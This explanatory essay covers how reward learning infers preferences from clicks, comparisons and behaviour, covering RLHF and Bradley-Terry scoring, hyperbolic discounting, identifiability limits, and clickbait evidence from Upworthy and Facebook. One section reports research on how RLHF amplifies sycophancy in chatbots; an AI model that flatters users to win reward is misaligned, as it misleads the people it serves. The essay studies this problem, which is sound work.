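# When reward learning mistakes impulse for preference: clickbait, temptation and sycophancy

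## How machines read preferences from choices

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers its goal from human behaviour. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal down as a formula, as with a helpful answer or a video worth watching. Most of the behaviour consists of choices, such as which headline a reader clicked or which of two chatbot answers a paid rater picked. The system uses records of these choices to estimate what people prefer, then supplies more of it. The estimates go wrong when people choose out of impulse, temptation or a liking for flattery, because those choices look the same in the records as considered ones.

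Suppose Ruth opens a video service on a Sunday night and clicks through clips about a celebrity feud until one in the morning. On Monday the service surveys her about what she wants more of, and she ticks history documentaries. By the following weekend, the only video she is glad to have watched is a short film on mending a tap, which she clicked once and would never have thought to request.

Ruth's clicks give her revealed preference, which is what an observer infers she prefers from what she chose. The survey gives her stated preference, which is what she says she prefers when asked. Her verdict at the weekend comes closest to an endorsed preference, one she stands by on reflection, with the relevant facts and outside the moment of choice. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, the economists Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) similarly distinguish revealed preferences from "normative" ones,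 which represent a person's actual interests. Normative preferences don't exactly match endorsed ones, since people sometimes knowingly endorse things that are bad for them.

Asking people what they want can reveal less about their preferences than observing their choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods with 267 American adults. Each subject made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent to choose for them, and then made 13 similar choices. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the later choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the written instructions. With only two of the earlier choices, it was as accurate as it was with the instructions. Instructions that an AI system wrote in the same setting did about as well as the choice data, so most of the gap arose because people had difficulty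 putting their preferences into words.

That experiment, however, tested predictions against what the subjects chose next under the same conditions. A system that had learned what Ruth chooses on Sunday nights would do well on such a test while still showing her feuds. Choice data also had its largest advantage among subjects who more often violated expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under risk, and an agent that copies their choices also copies their inconsistency.

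### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought learning from comparisons to deep neural networks. They showed contractors pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better for a given task. An average answer took three to five seconds. To get from these picks to scores they used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

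P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are hidden scores for the two items, and P is the chance that a person picks A. Equal scores give a 50% chance. If people pick A 62% of the time, solving the formula for the score gap gives ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so only the gaps between scores matter. Christiano and colleagues compared the scale with chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

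Nobody can compare every possible pair of answers, so developers train a neural network, called the reward model, to generalise from the pairs that people did compare. It takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual training rule. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, and training adjusts the network to make the average penalty small. If answer A wins 62 of 100 comparisons with answer B, the average penalty is 0.69 when the model scores the two equally, 0.66 when it scores A higher by 0.5, and 0.89 when it scores A higher by 2. Training therefore settles on a gap near 0.5, which reproduces the raters' split. The rule uses only which answer the rater chose, not how strongly they preferred it. Lambert notes that some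 early projects let raters mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers still reduced each mark to a win or a loss before training.

Once trained, the reward model scores the policy's output in place of the raters. The policy is the system that acts or answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring output more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. For a chatbot, developers start from a language model that can already follow users' questions, and they usually add a penalty for drifting far from that model, because the learned reward is only a proxy for what people want.

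Training can turn a modest preference in the data into a strong tendency in the policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) bases its theory of flattering chatbots on an idealised result of this training, in which the policy gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(strength × score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Strength is how hard the training pushes towards reward. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.5, the policy gives the better-scoring one 62% of the time at strength 1, which is how often the raters chose it, and 88% of the time at strength 4.

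### Clicks and observed actions

Comparisons are a special case of something broader. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of behaviour fit one scheme, in which a person picks from a set of options and the chance of each option rises exponentially with its reward:

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / (the sum of exp(β·r) over all the options)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is zero they pick at random, and when it is large they almost always pick the best option. With two options and β equal to 1, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

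To use the scheme, a designer has to decide what the person was choosing between. A driver who demonstrates a route chose it from all the routes available. Trying to recover a reward from such demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. Someone who hits a robot's off switch chose "stop here" over "carry on", so whatever the robot was about to do must have had a lower reward than stopping.

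In this scheme, a click is a choice among the items on the screen, and continuing to watch is a choice over leaving. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes how online platforms ordinarily estimate what users want from click rates and viewing time. Lambert lists similar signals from chatbot use, such as closing a tab or repeating a question, and warns that developers may adopt them without asking how the measurement interacts with the product.

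Jeon and colleagues point out that an implied set of options is risky because the designer may get it wrong. If the video service treats Ruth's click as a choice among twelve thumbnails, the click is evidence that she preferred the feud to the other eleven, but not that she preferred it to going to bed. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) raises a related limit. Revealed preferences are reliable only for choices people face, and Ruth's service has never offered her the option of ending her evening at 11 p.m.

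### Random noise and systematic error

All these methods assume that people choose the better option, apart from random errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the Bradley-Terry formula as a model of how a noisy or unreliable labeller produces answers. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers entirely at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

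Errors of this kind do limited harm because they go in both directions, so with enough data the better option is still chosen more often. The Healthcare Economist blog post *revealed preferences* (2008) quotes Beshears and colleagues on the same point: when similar people make error-prone decisions, their combined behaviour can reflect normative preferences that the individual decisions do not.

A systematic error shifts choices in the same direction each time. Suppose that Ruth, on reflection, ranks documentaries above feuds by 0.5 points. With random noise alone, she would pick the documentary 62% of the time. Late at night, the pull of the feud adds a point to its score, and she picks the documentary only 38% of the time. A reward model fitted to those clicks puts the documentary 0.5 points *below* the feud. The standard error of that estimate falls from about 0.2 after 100 choices to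 about 0.02 after 10,000, so more data makes the wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

A model could predict a person's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what they value, so accurate prediction does not expose the mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024) reports that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit and about half had tried within the past year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded. A forecast that nobody would quit would have been right about nine times in ten, but concluding from it that smokers wanted to keep smoking would have been wrong for about two thirds of them.

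Defaults, like temptation, can cause such errors. Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had enrolled six months after hire, compared with between 86% and 96% when the company enrolled them unless they objected. A reward model trained on the first set of records would infer that most workers prefer not to save through the plan, and one trained on the second would infer the opposite. The workers' tastes seem unlikely to have changed that much.

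### Signs that a choice was not endorsed

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough to align AI systems with people, because preferences may be misinformed or harmful, among other faults. Beshears and colleagues list circumstances that should raise suspicion about revealed preferences: passive acceptance of a default, complexity, little personal experience, marketing by third parties, and costs and benefits that come at different times. These warnings apply to kinds of situation, so to argue that a person did not endorse a particular choice, researchers look for evidence that the person had planned otherwise, later judged against the choice, judged it differently when better informed, or tried to remove the option.

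Broken plans are the easiest case to show with arithmetic. Beshears and colleagues imagine a person who gives half weight to everything after the present, a simple relative of hyperbolic discounting. A task takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 one period later. Well ahead of time, the person halves both numbers, so the task is worth 3 − 2 = 1. On the day, the effort counts in full and the task is worth 3 − 4 = −1, so the person drops it. Because the person has learned nothing new in between, the reversal is good evidence that the two choices cannot both express one stable preference. It does not show which choice to trust. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the wishes of the patient, long-run self as the person's "actual" preferences, and they present this as a perspective they adopt. Whether the preferences a person endorses deserve that authority is an ethical question. Real data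 are also harder to interpret because people sometimes change their plans for good reasons. If Ruth meant to be in bed by eleven but then heard that the feud involved a friend of hers, staying up was not a lapse.

Regret is informed by experience. By the weekend, Ruth knows what the clips were like, which she could only guess on Sunday night. Beshears and colleagues likewise give more weight to choices people make after long practice than to their first attempts. But regret mixes the quality of a decision with the luck of its outcome, so a sensible bet that lost can feel like a mistake. Satisfaction can also mislead. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through the interaction itself. If so, a user who is content after a year with a system may be reporting a taste that the system gave her.

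The best way to test whether a choice rests on a mistake of fact is to give the person fuller information. In one survey, American workers on average rated their own employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund. If a worker has put all her retirement savings into those shares, her choice may reveal little except confusion about risk, and it would be strong evidence of confusion if she changed her mind once she understood the risk. But it is hard to know whether someone has taken a fact in. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed and wiped out their employees' holdings of company stock, workers at other American firms did little to reduce theirs. They may have known the risk and accepted it, or they may never have connected the news to their own retirement plans, and their portfolios would look the same either way. The test also helps little with smokers, who may know the dangers well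 and smoke anyway.

Paying or acting to remove an option is a different kind of evidence, because it takes money or effort and is itself a choice. Even an observer who trusts only behaviour has to count it. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps while the guest who emptied it hopes the host will put the bowl somewhere else. The online counterpart is the user who goes "cold turkey" and deletes the account, and they observe that this is often the user whose engagement was highest. A deleted account is strong evidence that something was wrong, but it does not identify which items the user would rather not have seen, and some of the items may have been ones the user valued. People also leave for unrelated reasons, such as worries about privacy. If a user takes no such step, that shows very little, because only someone who foresees the temptation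 will take precautions against it.

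## Temptation in a simulated town

People who foresee a temptation behave differently from people who don't, even when both want the same thing. Evans and colleagues used this difference to infer preferences from lapses. Their simulated agents look for somewhere to eat in a small town with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. One agent, Alice, takes the shortest route to the cafe, but it runs past the second donut branch and she goes in.

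Alice's walk makes little sense if she wanted a donut all along, because the first branch was nearer to her starting point, or if she wanted to go to the cafe all along, because she never got there. A method that allows only for random errors has to treat part of the walk as an accident. Evans and colleagues could explain the whole walk by supposing that Alice preferred the cafe when she set out and the donut once it was close.

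### How the plan reverses

Discounting means giving a reward less weight because it comes later. Under exponential discounting, the usual assumption in reinforcement learning, every extra step of delay cuts the weight by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward that is d steps away has the weight

1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets how steeply the weight falls. With k = 1, moving a reward from now to the next step halves its weight, but moving it from ten steps away to eleven takes off only about 8%. A hyperbolic discounter might therefore take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, the same person switches and takes the $100.

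Evans and colleagues gave each restaurant two payoffs, one on arrival and one a step later, so a meal could be pleasant at first and unpleasant afterwards. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from their paper. Let k be 1. The donut gives 8 on arrival and −6 a step later, for a total of 2. The cafe gives 2 and then 6, for a total of 8. When Alice sets out, the donut shop on her route is 5 steps away and the cafe is 8. The donut is then worth 8/6 − 6/7 = 0.48 to her, and the cafe is worth 2/9 + 6/10 = 0.82. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 8 − 6/2 = 5, and the cafe, now 3 steps away, is worth 2/4 + 6/5 = 1.7.

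| Steps to the donut shop | Value of the donut | Value of the cafe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 1.70 |

When Alice is two steps from the door, she still plans to go to the cafe, but one step later she no longer does. The food hasn't changed, and she has learned nothing new. An exponential discounter would never switch like this, because each step along the route would raise the value of both meals by the same proportion, so the meal with the higher value at the start would keep it.

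What a hyperbolic discounter does also depends on how she expects to choose later. Alice is what Evans and colleagues call a naive agent. She plans as though her later self will weigh the options as she does now, so she sees no danger in the short route. Beth has the same tastes and the same k, but she is a sophisticated agent, meaning she predicts her later choices correctly. She knows she would get a donut if she took the short route, so she takes a longer one that avoids the shop.

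Suppose Beth's detour to the cafe takes 10 steps and the nearer donut branch is 4 steps from the start. Beth values the detour at 0.68, the nearer branch at 0.60, and the short route, which she knows will end at the other donut shop, at 0.48, so she takes the detour. If the detour took 12 steps, it would be worth 0.58, and she would go straight to the nearer branch. An observer would then see her walk directly to a donut shop, as someone who loved donuts would, although she ranks the cafe far higher in total. A sophisticated agent who expects to give in may as well do so early, so foresight can make a lapse harder to recognise.

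### Working backwards from the walk

Evans and colleagues inferred preferences by working backwards from the steps an agent took. They described each possible agent by five things: how much she values each restaurant, which ones she believes are open, whether she is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting, how large her k is, and how random her choices are. For each combination, a computer calculated the probability that such an agent would take the observed steps. They treated all values within set limits as equally probable at the start, then used Bayes' rule to work out which agents were likely given those steps.

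The method has to estimate the five together because the estimate of each depends on the others. In the invented example, suppose an observer knows everything except the cafe's later payoff. If Alice is naive, that payoff must be above 3.8, or she would have gone to the nearer donut branch at the start. It must also be below 22.5, or she would have walked past the second branch. If k were 0.2 instead of 1, the same walk would put the payoff between about 1.9 and 3.2. The model of Evans and colleagues gave the same kind of answer. If Alice was naive, she valued the cafe more than the donut shop, but not by enough to resist the donuts.

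Other explanations remain possible. Alice may choose very erratically, may not have known that the nearer branch was open, or may like the second branch better. If the noodle shop lies on Beth's detour and is closed, she may have been heading for noodles, found the door locked and gone on to the cafe. The method gives each explanation a probability, so after a single walk it usually produces a spread of possible preferences.

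### Three meals and fifty judges

In a harder test, Evans and colleagues used three episodes in which the same agent ate at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 (plus or minus 0.05) that she preferred the cafe, even though a simple count favours donuts. She had reached the cafe by Beth's long route, which is hard to explain if she preferred donuts, whereas temptation easily explains the two donut shop visits. A version of the model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the detour as noise. The 0.59 figure also depended on how much randomness the researchers allowed for, and it rose when they assumed from the start that very erratic behaviour was less likely.

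Fifty people saw the same three episodes, and 54% (plus or minus 7) judged that the agent preferred the cafe. That range includes the 50% that guessing would produce. It may also be too narrow, because if each person gave one yes-or-no answer, 7 points is one standard error and a 95% interval would be about 14 points either way. The result is therefore weak evidence that people reasoned as the model did. It does count against the idea that they simply tallied choices, since nearly all of them would then have answered "donuts".

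In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations for walks like Alice's and Beth's. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. But they had already watched the agent go to the cafe twice, and they knew she had accurate information about the town. When 71 others wrote their own explanations without this background, they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. So people favoured temptation as an explanation when they had independent evidence of what the agent wanted, and a system that learns from clicks lacks this evidence.

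All these experiments compared the model with onlookers' intuitions. Alice is a figure on a grid, so nobody could ask her the next day whether she stood by her choice to eat the donut. In the model, her real preference is defined as the undiscounted total, and onlookers' agreement shows at most that they find this definition natural. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard than human inferences as one of two priorities for later work.

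### Why more behaviour is not enough

Evans and colleagues could recognise Alice's lapse because they had decided beforehand which biases she might have. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a system cannot discover a person's biases from behaviour alone, however much data it has. They split a person into a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which is the rule that turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases. They then assumed that an observer knew exactly what she would do in every situation.

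Even so, any reward can fit the behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Alice may love the cafe and be weak-willed, or she may love noodles and have some elaborate quirk that sends her past the noodle shop every time. Both explanations predict the same future behaviour, so observing her for longer can't show which is right.

The natural reply is that the account with the elaborate quirk is absurd, and that a sensible observer would choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this reply by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Three absurd accounts turn out to be about as short as any can be:

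- Alice wants nothing, and simply behaves as she does.
- Alice is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does at each moment.
- Alice wants the opposite of everything she does, and always picks the worst option available.

Each account needs a description of Alice's behaviour and a few extra lines of code. Any rival account must also contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter. The account in which Alice is perfectly rational takes revealed preference to its limit, since it implies that she could never make a mistake.

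The same trick works on sensible explanations, such as the one in which Alice values the cafe but gives in to temptation. We can reverse the sign of every reward and replace her planner with one that reverses the sign again before it acts. Her behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer, but she now wants the opposite. We therefore cannot use simplicity to tell even whether an outcome is good or bad for her.

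These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, because somebody could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, but did not prove, that sensible accounts are considerably longer than the absurd ones. A full account of a person's biases would need a great deal of detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and their judgements vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. The sign-reversal result does not depend on this argument.

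One objection is that people work out what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as acting sensibly. On this view, Evans and colleagues may well be right about Alice, but they could not have learned it from her walk alone. They supplied the assumptions when they limited the possible biases to false beliefs, hyperbolic discounting and random error. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions, with enough data, will settle the rest.

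They also sketched a way to use evidence other than behaviour. Suppose a poker player with a strong hand calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and have estimated her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confident manner that he holds the better hand. She acts the same way in both cases but reasons differently, so someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell what she wants. To do this with a person, however, researchers would first have to know what the activity in her brain represents.

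In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from pairs of clips, reached a related conclusion without a theorem. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem because it removes every practical obstacle, and he thought it was still wide open.

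His reason starts from the difference between predicting what a person will do and knowing what she values. A system that acted for Alice using a perfectly accurate model of her behaviour would take her into the donut shop. To do better than Alice, the system has to know which parts of her behaviour to keep and discard. That information comes from the model of her errors, not from predicting her behaviour more accurately.

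Christiano accepted that simple error models work in narrow tasks where people are close to rational, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. A video service has a narrow task, but that may not help much, because people like Ruth are not close to rational when they use it late at night. Christiano also took seriously the possibility that the question has no factual answer, and that progress in cognitive science would show it to be badly defined.

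### A known bias can still hide the preference

Even if researchers knew that a person discounts hyperbolically, and knew her k, her behaviour might not fully determine her preferences. Skalse and Abate (2025) studied how much an observer with unlimited data could learn in this case in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Partial identifiability means the data narrow down the reward but leave several candidates that fit equally well.

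They illustrated the problem with a gym membership. As in the task that Beshears and colleagues imagined, the effort comes before the benefit, so exercising looks worthwhile in advance but not when the time comes. A naive agent joins and never exercises, while a sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't join. Skalse and Abate added a resolute agent, who sticks to her plan and exercises. All three would behave alike under exponential discounting, because it is the only form of discounting that never produces such reversals.

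In the donut example, an observer who knows that k is 1 but sees only what Alice does at the shop door can't tell whether her choice is a lapse or a sound decision. A donut that gives 8 now and −6 a step later is worth 5 to her at the door. A donut that gives nothing now and 10 a step later is also worth 5, so she would make the same choice. But the first donut totals 2, which is worse than the cafe's 8, and the second totals 10, which is better.

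In this case, watching Alice from the beginning would settle the matter. When she set out, the better donut would have been worth 1.67 at the nearer branch, twice as much as the cafe, so she would have gone straight there. In general, though, an observer can't assume that only the meals matter to her, since any step of the walk might be pleasant or unpleasant. As in the Bradley-Terry model, her choices at each spot reveal only the differences between the values of the available actions, not their overall level.

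With exponential discounting at a known rate, this leftover freedom is harmless, because all the rewards that fit the behaviour agree on the best plan. With hyperbolic discounting, they can disagree. Skalse and Abate proved that in nearly every environment with a fixed maximum length, and for any true reward, there is another reward that produces identical behaviour in a hyperbolic agent but recommends a different plan to a patient one. The proof requires that the two agents discount the first step of delay differently. Alice meets this condition because, with k = 1, she gives the next step half weight, while an agent who did not discount would give it full weight. A system meant to help Alice as her patient self would choose therefore can't tell from her behaviour which plan is right, even with more data from the same environment.

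The theorem shows that a misleading alternative always exists, but not that anyone would find it plausible. Outside assumptions can rule out alternatives, and Evans and colleagues used them this way when they attached payoffs to restaurants. For related models of choice, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a condition from van der Laan and colleagues under which the data determine the reward exactly. The observer must know some way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every situation. That might be reasonable for a machine that can be left idle, but it's less clear what the equivalent would be for a person deciding how to spend an evening.

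### When a bias helps

A bias can help an observer infer what someone values. In the invented example, an observer could infer from Alice's lapse both a lower and an upper limit on how much she valued the cafe's later payoff. If she had been perfectly patient and gone to the cafe, the observer would have learned only that she valued it more than the donut. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that this advantage is common when the observer knows what the bias is.

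The researchers simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and hyperbolic discounting, and had a program infer each simulated person's reward from her actions. They used simulation so that they would know the true rewards. With real people, they would have had to infer those rewards first, which was the problem they were studying. In small, randomly generated environments, every kind of irrationality except a distorted view of gains and losses led to better inference than perfect rationality did, at least at some strengths.

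A driving simulation shows why. A driver has to merge between two cars, and an observer tries to infer which of four possible rewards she has, each placing a different weight on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever her reward, so her driving removes almost none of the observer's uncertainty. A driver who plans only three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed, and otherwise merges, so her driving removes about half of the uncertainty.

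The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When the program assumed that a systematically biased person made only random errors, its estimates could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its starting guess. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward nearby because a larger one was too far off for her to take into account. The program concluded that the nearby reward was nearly as good as the distant one. A service makes the same mistake when it treats Ruth's clicks on feuds as slightly unreliable evidence that she wants to see them.

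Chan and colleagues also found that a program that knew the kind of bias but had its strength wrong often did much better than one that assumed random noise. This is encouraging for methods like that of Evans and colleagues, which are unlikely to get every detail of a real person right. It does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because the researchers had created the bias in the simulations and could tell the program what kind it was, whereas somebody would have to judge what kind of bias a real person has.

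### Highbrow films in the post

There is also evidence of this reversal in real customers, who chose films to watch later and then chose again when they had them at home. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) studied customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that sent DVDs by post. Customers on its most popular plan paid a flat monthly fee to keep three films at a time, with no late fees. They listed the films they wanted in order, and when they returned one, the company sent the next available film on the list. The list recorded what a customer wanted to watch later, and the order of returns roughly recorded what she chose to watch once the films arrived.

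The data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006. To separate temptations from good intentions, Milkman and colleagues used ratings from 145 American volunteers, who scored each film on how much one should watch it and how much one would want to watch it. Five hundred of the rated films were in the Quickflix catalogue. The researchers used those scores to estimate scores for all 17,258 films from their genre, age and other features. Documentaries were generally classed as "should" films, and horror and comedy as "want" films.

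Customers kept the "should" films longer. They kept a film one standard deviation higher on the scale about 2% longer, after the researchers allowed for differences between customers. At the extremes, the model predicted that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Customers were also more likely to return two films out of order when the first was more of a "should" film than the second. Among almost 12,000 pairs of films rented one after the other, they reversed the order 13.3% of the time in that case, and 11.3% of the time when the first film was less of a "should" film.

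The difference is in the direction that hyperbolic discounting predicts, and it's probably an underestimate, because in many pairs the customer had already watched the first film when the second arrived. Still, it is small, and customers often reversed the order even when the first film was the more tempting one. Most reversals must therefore have had a cause other than temptation, such as mood or company, so a system that treated every reversal as a lapse would usually be wrong. When Milkman and colleagues examined customers individually, only about 55% showed the expected tendency to keep "should" films longer.

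As with the judgements about Alice, the labels came from outsiders. Volunteers classified the films, but nobody asked the customers whether they regretted putting off the documentary. A customer might sensibly save a demanding film for a free evening, or keep a film longer because she liked it and wanted to watch it again. To test such explanations, Milkman and colleagues looked at customers as they gained experience, and found that the gap between "should" and "want" films shrank. They reasoned that if the delay had been a good strategy, practice would not have reduced it. The result supports their reading, although experienced customers may also have become better at picking highbrow films they would enjoy.

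If customers were learning to resist temptation, their behaviour is harder to interpret than Alice's. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for inferring preferences from imperfect choices, including Evans and colleagues' method, assume that a person behaves in a fixed way. Suppose a customer leaves her documentaries unwatched for two weeks in March but watches them within days in June. A model that gives her a constant k cannot represent growing self-control, so it can explain the change only as chance or as a greater liking for documentaries.

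## Clickbait: clicks made before the article is read

People can also choose badly without any temptation, because they have to choose before they know what they are getting. When Ruth clicks a headline, she has read perhaps fifteen words and none of the article. The service logs her click, which reflects what she expects, before she finds out whether the article is any good. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019) attributes this to the fact that readers can judge the quality of any information product only by consuming it.

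A clickbait headline or thumbnail gets clicks by making the content seem better than it is. In Evans and colleagues' town, Alice knew what a donut would be like and ate one anyway. A reader who falls for clickbait may instead have perfect self-control but a false belief about the article, so a system that corrected her clicks for hyperbolic discounting would still get her preferences wrong. Evans and colleagues' model could represent her mistake because it allowed for false beliefs, but it would have to infer what she believed about the article, and click records don't contain that information.

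The headline that gets more clicks can leave fewer readers glad they read the article. In an invented example, a newspaper tests two headlines for an article about a town that turned its old bank into a free library, showing each 1,000 times. Headline A is "You won't believe what this town did with its old bank." It gets 80 clicks, but only 20 of those readers are glad they read the article, because most of the others were hoping for a scandal. Headline B is "Town turns old bank into free library." It gets 50 clicks and 40 glad readers, some of whom would have ignored headline A.

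If a reward model treats each click as a vote, A gets 80 of the 130 votes, and the Bradley-Terry formula scores it ln(80/50), or 0.47, above B. If only glad readers' votes count, B scores 0.69 above A. Collecting more clicks would not reverse the click-based ranking, because the error is systematic.

A click that ends in disappointment isn't always a mistake. Suppose a good article is worth 10 points to a reader and a bad one is worth −1 because it wastes her time. Headline A gives her a 25% chance of a good article, so clicking is worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 points on average, and she might sensibly click even if she knew the odds. Headline B would still be better for the newspaper's readers as a whole, giving them 390 points in total, compared with 140 for headline A.

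### The Upworthy headline tests

Upworthy, an American site founded in 2012, was one of the most successful early publishers of clickbait. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story. They tested the most promising ones by showing visitors different versions at random and comparing click rates. According to *TEA-Time* (2026), the Upworthy Research Archive holds 32,487 of these tests, run from January 2013 to April 2015. *LOLA* (2024) counts 538 million showings and 8.2 million clicks in these tests. That is about 15 clicks per 1,000 showings, far fewer than in the invented example.

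Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used the archive to find out whether negative words attract clicks. They registered their hypotheses after working with a small part of the data and before receiving the main part, which had 22,743 tests. Many of those tests varied only the picture, so the researchers removed tests with a single headline. This left 12,448 tests with 53,699 headlines, 205 million showings and 2.8 million clicks. They counted negative words, such as "wrong" and "awful", with a standard dictionary and compared headlines for the same story.

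In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes to an average click rate of 1.39%, so a negative word added roughly one click per 3,000 showings. The effect also varied by emotion. Words linked to sadness raised the click rate, words linked to fear lowered it, and words linked to anger had no clear effect. Click rates could differ much more between whole headlines. One story had a click rate of 0.92% when the headline was about a woman raped at work whose boss tried to silence her, and 0.21% when it was a request for 12 minutes from supporters of the troops.

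Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, so its readers may have wanted positive stories even when they clicked on negative headlines. The tests can't show whether they did, and Robertson and colleagues make no claim about readers' subjective experience. The archive records only how many times each headline was shown and clicked, not who clicked, how long they read or whether they were glad they did. Negative words also don't necessarily make a headline clickbait, since the negative headline on a grim story may be more accurate and may attract the readers who would value the story.

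The archive also has a fault, which its maintainers described in 2024, after Robertson and colleagues had published. Between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, a badly configured cache served one version of a headline at a time instead of choosing at random for each visitor. *TEA-Time* reports the maintainers' estimate that this affected about 22% of the tests. Robertson and colleagues' sample spans the faulty period. In the affected tests, a difference in clicks may reflect when people visited. There is no obvious reason this would favour negative words, so it probably doesn't change the direction of the result, but the 2.3% is less certain than its narrow margin of error suggests.

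Upworthy's headlines drew fewer clicks as the site got older. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the style worked best while it was new to readers. If so, readers were learning from disappointment to expect less, and the click rate was slowly becoming a better measure of what they valued. A change in the site's audience could also explain the decline.

### Facebook looks at what follows the click

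Upworthy spread its stories through social media. In August 2014, Facebook, whose News Feed ranks posts for each user, announced measures against clickbait in *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014). El-Arini and Tang defined click-baiting as posting a link with a headline that encourages people to click without telling them much about what they will see. Such posts got many clicks, so Facebook showed them to more people and placed them higher in the feed, where they could get even more clicks. When Facebook surveyed users, however, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. El-Arini and Tang did not report the sample size or the wording of the questions.

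The preference people stated in Facebook's survey conflicted with their clicks, but the survey could not show which links had disappointed them. To identify those links, Facebook began to consider how long people stayed away from Facebook after clicking. If they came straight back, they probably hadn't found what they wanted.

To see what this corrects, suppose that glad readers of the library article stay for three minutes and disappointed ones leave after six seconds. Suppose also that the newspaper publishes a train strike notice under headline C, and that the notice takes half a minute to read.

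| Headline | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Glad readers | Average minutes per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: vague hint about the bank | 80 | 20 | 0.8 |
| B: bank is now a library | 50 | 40 | 2.4 |
| C: train strike notice | 50 | 45 | 0.5 |

Reading time ranks B above A, as it should, but it also ranks the strike notice below the clickbait, even though the notice left the most readers glad. Matt Galligan of the news service Circa raised this problem within days of the announcement. Chartbeat's *On the Facebook News Feed Algorithm Changes* quotes his objection that Circa's whole goal was brevity and that it wasn't clickbait.

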